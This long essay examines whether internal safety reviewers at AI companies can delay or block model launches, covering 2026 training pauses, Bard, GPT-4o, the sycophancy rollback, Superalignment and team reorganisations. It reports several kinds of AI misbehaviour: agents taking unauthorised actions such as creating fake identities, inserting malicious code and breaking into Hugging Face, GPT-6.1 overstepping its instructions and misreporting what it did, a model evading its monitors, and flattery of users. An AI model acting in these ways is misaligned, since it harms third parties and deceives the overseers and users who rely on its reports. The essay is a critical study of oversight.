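Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed news in late July that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that the institute had documented 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos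 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

In mid-August, Anthropic's public position was that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's slowdown. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training too. The pause is compatible with the earlier position, since a company can pause until its safeguards are in place and then argue that no further pause is necessary. But outsiders who compared the two companies in August did not know that Anthropic had paused.

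As with OpenAI, the pause followed an embarrassing incident, and an external evaluator had documented much of the misbehaviour. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work is harder to explain that way, because it began in April, three months before the incidents became public. Taking that many people off products is expensive, but Anthropic had just built an unusually good hacking tool and had selfish reasons to protect its own systems. It also did not connect the move to advice from a risk group.

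In November a spokesperson said that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for a recent model so that it could improve security. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text, so a delay there sets back the model's whole schedule. Few outsiders would notice such a delay. The company did not disclose the model's name, how long the delay lasted or who asked for it.

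### Reasons the companies might have stopped anyway

Public incidents, rather than internal reviewers, could explain these decisions. That fits the training pauses at both companies, which all followed revelations about agents that had got out of control. It is a weaker explanation for the restrictions on Astra's cyber abilities, which came from tests of a model that had caused no scandal. Even there, the attack on Hugging Face may have made managers more willing to listen to reviewers, because the danger of an AI agent breaking into another company had been hypothetical until July.

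The incidents also changed opinion beyond the safety teams. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Pachocki. Nolan reported that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the training pauses. If they were right, pressure from the workforce as a whole was decisive, and a risk group that made the same request a year earlier might have failed.

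The US government can delay a launch without help from a company's internal risk group. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.6 while officials examined the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI agreed and released it on July 9, weeks later than planned (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The company objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from people who need them. Also in June, the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns. It eased the restrictions around the start of July.

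OpenAI held back two flagship models, GPT-5.6 and, a month later, Astra, for some weeks each because of what they could do to other people's computers. The two delays differed in who acted first. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests that the company had decided before contacting officials. But officials were also working on a process for reviewing models before release, so OpenAI may have expected a request and acted before it came.

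By late September, President Donald Trump was pressing against a slowdown. Asked about the risks, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 two days later, the day before AI executives were due to meet him, so it seems unlikely that the company was obeying the White House. It may have wanted to satisfy members of Congress, who were pressing the companies to slow down, or to show that the industry could police itself.

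Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that Nolan put at around a trillion dollars. These plans could explain either haste or caution, so they are weak evidence of why a company chose one over the other. Investors pay for growth, so delaying a product does more financial damage than usual in the months before a listing. But they also dislike surprises, so another break-in would do more damage too. Even among Anthropic's existing investors, some wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, while another told Axios that the company's warnings were credible.

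The most serious alternative explanation for the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 is that the model was a bad product. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and a single false report about a payment or a deleted file could drive a customer away. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought it "peculiar that we even debate" whether to withhold it. If he is right, even a company with no interest in public safety might have cancelled the launch.

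OpenAI's decision to release the previous model, GPT-6, supports this explanation. It released GPT-6 even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but withheld GPT-6.1 because the model deceived its users. Both are safety problems, but customers would notice only the deception. The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-6's weakness showed up mainly when testers told the model to evade its monitors, and GPT-6.1's faults may have been worse by any standard. Still, it makes the cancellation weaker evidence that OpenAI will sacrifice its own interests to protect other people. The limits on Astra's hacking abilities and on Mythos are better evidence of such a sacrifice, because they took away something many customers wanted.

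### Models that no one plans to release

None of these cases covers models that stay inside the company. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen in all, said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

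Each company gives up less than it seems to by holding back its best product, because it can still use the model for its own research. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The more useful a model is to AI researchers, the less its developer gives up by refusing to sell it, so a reviewer may find it fairly easy to stop a release and very hard to stop internal deployment.

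Internal use also carries risks. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for the public, so a review that began only when OpenAI prepared a release would not have examined it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

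Earlier in the summer, before it introduced the blocking evaluation for Astra, OpenAI paused another internal deployment to build new safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause and OpenAI's openness about it. But he worried that people had become numb to misbehaving models, and he expected developers to respond only when the misbehaviour interfered with a deployment they were already planning.

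## What happened when reviewers objected and the company went ahead

When companies have gone ahead despite a reviewer's doubts, an executive has seldom read a clear "no" and overruled it. The closest example is Google's launch of its chatbot Bard. In the other well-documented cases, leaders set the launch date before the tests, testers could describe their worry only as a feeling, managers bypassed the review body, or the reviewers approved something indefensible.

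### Advice that passed through a manager

Google's responsible innovation group assessed new products for possible harm, but its members could only advise. Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot* reports that Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, told the group that it might have to compromise to speed up Bard's launch as the company hurried to respond to ChatGPT. Parts of Bard had not reached some of Google's quality thresholds. Gennai suggested that a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough.

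In February 2023 another employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message group and added, "please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. The next month, members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation (Insurance Journal, *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023). Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment.

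Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to a group of executives. Both accounts could be true, since she could have added risks to the list and also removed the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready. Executives who received only the list may not have learned that the reviewers opposed the launch. The public accounts don't establish which version the executives read.

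There was a case for a limited release of Bard, since many of the known complaints were about wrong answers and Google would learn how people used the product. But the reviewers had judged whether Bard could do harm, and calling it an experiment didn't change what it would tell users. One employee told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of any product labeled an experiment.

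Google had been willing to hold back an earlier chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but the reviewers' advice became much harder to follow once a rival had a popular product.

### A launch date set before the tests

OpenAI's leaders chose a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, before safety staff had tested the final version. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its *Preparedness Framework*, then only months old. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

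A representative of the Preparedness team gave a milder account. He said a week was enough for the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the process and had human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

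The fallback plan made a bad result easier to act on, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date and given up only the improvements it had made since the earlier version. But someone had to recognise a bad result in time, and the Preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. A committee can check in a few hours or days whether the scores are below the warning marks. It is much harder to work out whether the tests were demanding enough or whether a surprising score needs a second experiment.

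Employees complained about how OpenAI had treated the process, but they expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody is known to have argued that it was too dangerous to release. The episode suggests that a deadline can weaken a review even when nobody rejects the reviewers' advice, because the tests had to fit into whatever time was left once the date was fixed. It is poor evidence that the company released a dangerous model.

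OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had initially held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The following year, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested its models rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. If they were right, OpenAI was by then not keeping its promise to allow more time.

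### Testers' impressions against favourable numbers

By spring 2025 OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every few months, and each update went through several checks. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge its manner, in what they called a "vibe check". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

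Engineers made many versions of that April's update and tried a handful on users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reported that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep the conversation going.

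OpenAI released the HH update on April 25. Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the model's sycophancy, its tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests, partly to training. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. The company thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

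The A/B test shared this weakness. A user who is told that his business plan is brilliant may press the thumbs-up button and return the next day, and both actions count in the model's favour. OpenAI therefore had two measurements that seemed to support HH independently, but an increase in flattery alone could have raised both, so they were no reason to dismiss the testers' impression.

OpenAI also had research that should have made it wary of counting return visits as a success. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

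Accounts differ on how plainly the testers objected. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the update, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* took the missing test as a sign that OpenAI had released the update prematurely.

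OpenAI acknowledged that it had considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts but launched it because users liked it, a decision it described as "the wrong call". Its original reasoning had some merit, since testers may often feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. But the objection failed even though OpenAI could have waited a few weeks with little disruption. ChatGPT already had a recent version to run on, and OpenAI expected users to find the new one only subtly different.

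Withdrawing HH only partly corrected the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that Sam Altman's public comments suggested was also too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so the decision to launch it can't explain most of these cases. Keeping GG may have mattered more, because hundreds of millions of people went on using it.

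### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch and to treat hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its most demanding commitment was to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts about HH could have been enough to block its release.

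The company did some of this. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 in 2026 also fits the promise, since deception was one of the reasons for the cancellation.

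But GPT-6.1's reviewers could cite faults that staff had measured in two evaluations, while the testers of HH had only an impression, which the numbers contradicted. There appears to be no public case since then in which OpenAI blocked a launch on an impression alone while its usage figures looked good. The company has shown that it will act on bad behaviour it can measure, but that is easier than what it promised to do.

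Commercial pressure also returned quickly. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could still block a bad update while pursuing that goal, but a tester with a vague worry about a popular version would again have to persuade managers who had been told to increase usage.

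### Sexual content in ChatGPT

Some of OpenAI's reviewers had won an early argument about emotional dependence on chatbots. In 2020 the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought working with Replika was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

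Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Before OpenAI had its own chatbot, the people who foresaw this harm had persuaded it to restrict other companies' products. After ChatGPT became its main business, a similar restriction would have limited OpenAI's sales.

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, and had not received an answer when it announced the plan. The council was free to advise against it, but OpenAI would then have had to withdraw a public promise to its customers.

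### Reviews that managers skipped

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, and Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021. If a model passed certain capability thresholds, the board was supposed to review it before its first release. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, Microsoft avoided this review in 2022, when it quietly tested a new version of its search engine Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that the board never approved the test. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

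When Kokotajlo made the allegation in 2024, Microsoft denied it. Frank Shaw, a company spokesperson, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald. He also said that a predecessor to the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* quoted an earlier company statement, which described tests in India that began in late 2020 with older models.

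In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. Their investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft, despite its earlier denial, has confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation establishes which model Microsoft used, but the claims about OpenAI's advice and the missing clearance still rest on the reporters' sources and on Kokotajlo.

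Microsoft has also said that it and OpenAI used the joint process to review GPT-4. That is compatible with what happened in India, because the board could have approved the model for public launch after Microsoft had already tried it on users there, who did not know they were using an unreviewed model. The disagreement is partly about whether a quiet trial counts as a release.

The board also depended on the companies to bring it models. OpenAI supplied the technology but could not give Microsoft orders. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft went ahead, and in early 2023 the chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

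OpenAI's directors did not get a full account of the joint board's work either. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them about the test in India. Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which he had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam.

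More evidence emerged in 2026 from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati testified about a new model due for review by an internal safety board. She said Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Murati was well placed to know what Altman had told her, but her testimony doesn't prove that the company skipped the review, since she or the lawyers could have corrected the mistake before launch.

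Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true, and Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying Schizer, and Molo still had to prove the facts he had asked Schizer to assume. But Schizer's reasoning applies to any skipped review. If a company releases a model without checking it and nothing goes wrong, it has been lucky, and the next model may be more dangerous.

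The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Musk had sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, so the verdict doesn't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo went through a safety review.

### Reviewers who approved the rules

Meta's reviewers are not known to have objected to the company's chatbot rules. In August 2025 Reuters revealed the contents of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had its chief ethicist.

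Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies. The rules also forbade chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had thought about the subject and decided what to prohibit. That makes it less likely that reviewers simply overlooked the passages, though they can miss a bad example in a document that long.

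The reviewers may have shared the product teams' view of what was acceptable, as the capture argument would predict, or each department may have assumed that another had examined the hardest passages. The public evidence doesn't show which. A veto would not have helped in either case, because the reviewers had no objection to enforce. Meta's records would have shown that all the right departments had approved the rules, which stayed in force until a journalist asked about them.

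## Do the groups last, and should they be separate from the teams that build models?

A reviewer who loses an argument over one launch can raise it again at the next if the company still has the risk group. Several companies have closed such groups or moved their staff to other teams. The reason they have often given is that safety work goes better inside the teams that build the products.

### The record of closures

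The table lists the best-known cases. It includes groups of outsiders at Google and DeepMind, because the companies set them up to do a similar job and could close them just as easily.

| Group | Founded | Ended | Lifespan | Stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | March 26, 2019 | April 4, 2019 | 9 days | The council could not work as Google had intended | Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions |
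| DeepMind Health: Independent Review Panel | 2016 | November 2018 | About two years | The panel suited a British unit, not a global one | The health team moved to Google without the panel |
| DeepMind: separate legal structure | Never created | Talks ended in 2021 | None | Unclear | A board made up mostly of Google executives |
| Microsoft: Ethics and Society | Date not firm | March 2023 | Unknown | Product teams should do more of the work | Product teams; a separate office kept the company-wide rules |
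| Meta: Responsible AI | 2019 | November 2023 | About four years | To bring staff closer to product development | Mostly the generative AI product team |
| Meta: risk reviews done by people | Date not firm | Automation began in 2025 | Unknown | Faster decisions | An AI system, with people for new or complicated cases |
| OpenAI: Superalignment | July 5, 2023 | May 17, 2024 | 317 days | To integrate the work more deeply with other research | Other research teams |
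| OpenAI: AGI Readiness | Date not firm | October 2024 | Unknown | Closed as its leader resigned | Other teams |
| OpenAI: Mission Alignment | September 25, 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |
| OpenAI: Preparedness | October 2023 | Disputed | 33 months, if it ended in July 2026 | Closer integration with model development | Separate leads for each type of risk |

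Google's council had eight members and closed before it met. Thousands of employees had protested against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for something stronger than a council, a legal structure that would keep the most powerful AI out of a single company's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

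Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft closed it a month after launching its Bing chatbot.

Meta's second entry concerns automation rather than an ordinary closure. NPR reported in 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and safety risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said this applied to low-risk decisions. A company can evidently keep its review process while removing most of the people who might object.

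Disbanding OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may have been less of a loss than the team's name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission and that it had only seven employees, though Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a description of its work as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left the company about five months later.

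This table can't provide a reliable failure rate, because groups that close get more news coverage than groups that continue. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group dates from the same year. Companies also reorganise other parts of the business. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer and lost its former chief operating officer, and it had recently shut down its video app, Sora. Showing that safety groups are unusually short-lived would require comparing them with product and research teams at the same companies, and no such comparison appears to have been published.

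Some closures also come with replacements. Morris (2024) noted that soon after Superalignment ended, OpenAI announced a new safety committee, which now belongs to its board. A committee of directors can't do a research team's experiments, but a count of closures alone would leave the committee out.

Counting groups can also overstate how well they last, because a group can keep its name while losing the people who gave it influence. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reports that Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 and that the company moved him to another research job the following summer. A later head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026. The Safety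 Advisory Group had reportedly been working under her in 2025.

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

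With that wording, OpenAI promised less than many people assumed. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have promised 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. Five units would be 5% of a total of 100, but if the total doubled every year, they would be less than 1% of it by the fourth year.

OpenAI also did not have to spread the computing power evenly. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody had explained to the team how to calculate its share. The share might have been 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

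The team received little computing power on any of these readings. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more between budgets, but leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who helped make the decisions.

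In passages from The New Yorker's 2026 investigation quoted by the blog thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati about the shortfall, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

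In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it was still keeping the promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said there that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also reserved the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described work on the safety of existing products as additional. Counting that work towards the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep.

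Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the work. He left for Anthropic that August.

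Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. He had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortages had begun earlier. Both accounts could be right, because the promise had no agreed measure or schedule. The team had therefore needed someone influential to argue for it from the start, and losing Sutskever's help could have made existing shortages worse.

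There was a reasonable argument for spending the computing power elsewhere. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about controlling much later ones. Fortune cited several leading AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought fears about AI threatening humanity were overblown. If they were right, denying scarce chips to a speculative project was good management. But that would be a reason not to make the promise, and OpenAI benefited from making it, since Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

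On paper, Superalignment was one of the most independent safety teams in the industry, with its own leaders, its own staff and a public mission. But it had to ask executives for the compute its experiments needed, so they could decide at a quarterly budget meeting how much research it did.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI went further in July 2026 by putting safety and research under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told colleagues that he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese, according to Zeff, who had seen the memo.

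Chen's reason, he wrote, was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also said in a statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The commentator aidatumpoint wrote in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the person responsible for research. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Either the first attempt had not lasted or management wanted to go further.

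The reorganisation came before OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face. News of Chen's memo came out on July 10, nine days before the security alert that led the company to discover what its agents had done. OpenAI therefore had to handle the worst safety failure in its history with a structure less than two weeks old.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. It said senior staff in other teams had taken over its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported Brockman's explanation that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also quoted an anonymous source who described "a bubbling sense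 of anxiety" among staff that the company wasn't concentrating hard enough.

OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Two outlets that had repeated the story then amended their articles. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added the denial but kept its original text, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

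In both accounts, specialists lead the work on each type of risk, and Scandinaro has moved on. He now studies what would happen if AI systems improved themselves. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times did not dispute that the specialists report to Jain, and OpenAI did not dispute that it had merged safety with research.

The remaining disagreement is over whether these specialists still form a team. An outsider could settle it by finding out whether they share a budget, whether any staff work across all the subjects, and who combines the separate findings. Jain could combine them, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. Before the change, OpenAI had a senior person who worked only on catastrophic risk. By either account, it now has several people who each cover part of that risk, under a manager who also has other duties.

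Whether the team was "disbanded" matters less than it seemed to in August. By OpenAI's account, the company kept the team but lost the separate post at its head, while by the Financial Times's account it lost both. Either way, the company kept testing for catastrophic risks, and a month later it published detailed tests of Astra's abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

### The case for merging

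The main advantage of putting safety staff among the engineers is that they can act earlier. Suppose engineers decide in March to let their agents install software from the internet. A safety analyst who attends their meetings can ask for a test before training starts, when a change takes an afternoon. A reviewer in another department may first see the finished model in June, after the company has announced a launch date, and the same change could then require retraining the model. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem with GPT-4o in 2024, when they had to fit their tests into one week.

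Analysts who work alongside engineers also learn things that nobody would put in a report, such as which test results surprised people, which safeguard broke last month, and which engineer thinks a new method is risky. The Next Web points out that central teams can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

Superalignment's experience gives some support to merging risk groups with the teams that build models. The team was separate enough that others could refuse its requests, and those who did refuse did not need its results to finish their own work. If safety tests are part of a training run, the engineers need them too. A leader in charge of both safety and training can also move computing power between them without departments having to negotiate.

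These benefits are real, but a company would probably cite them whether it wanted to involve its reviewers earlier or to weaken them. Microsoft and Meta gave similar explanations when they moved responsible AI work into product teams in 2022 and 2023. What safety staff can do after the merger is better evidence than the company's explanation. If the merger works as Chen intended, they should be present when engineers plan a training run, and should be able to point to plans that changed before anyone built anything.

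### The case for separation

A company needs someone to add up the risks from different fields. For example, a company might accept a 5% chance that a model causes a disaster. Its specialists in cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement each estimate a 2% chance in their own field, and each is satisfied because 2% is under the limit. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 6%, so the model should fail. The specialists made no mistake, but none of them had the job of combining the estimates. Dangers can also combine. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research might copy itself to another company's computers and carry on working there, which neither specialist would predict from the evidence in their own field.

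Something similar happened before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff close to the models saw warning signs in May, as supporters of merging would expect, but no one at the company connected those signs with the outage in July.

That doesn't clearly favor separation, however, because OpenAI had a separate Preparedness team at the time. Having that team evidently didn't ensure that the warning reached it or that it acted. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Such rules could work with either structure, and they address what went wrong more directly than reorganizing teams would.

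Separation also makes it easier to object, since an analyst inside a research programme may have to tell the boss who sets her pay that the programme should stop. Even if the analyst is brave and the boss is fair, the structure affects who hears about their disagreement. When safety and research have different chiefs, a serious dispute between them has to go to someone above both, usually the chief executive. If one person runs both, she can settle the dispute herself, and people above her may never learn about it.

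OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reduces this danger, since it receives evidence on every type of risk and advises the chief executive. It could combine that evidence, which separate specialists can't do. But the reports it reads come from staff who now work under a research leader, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many of the group's members also work under one.

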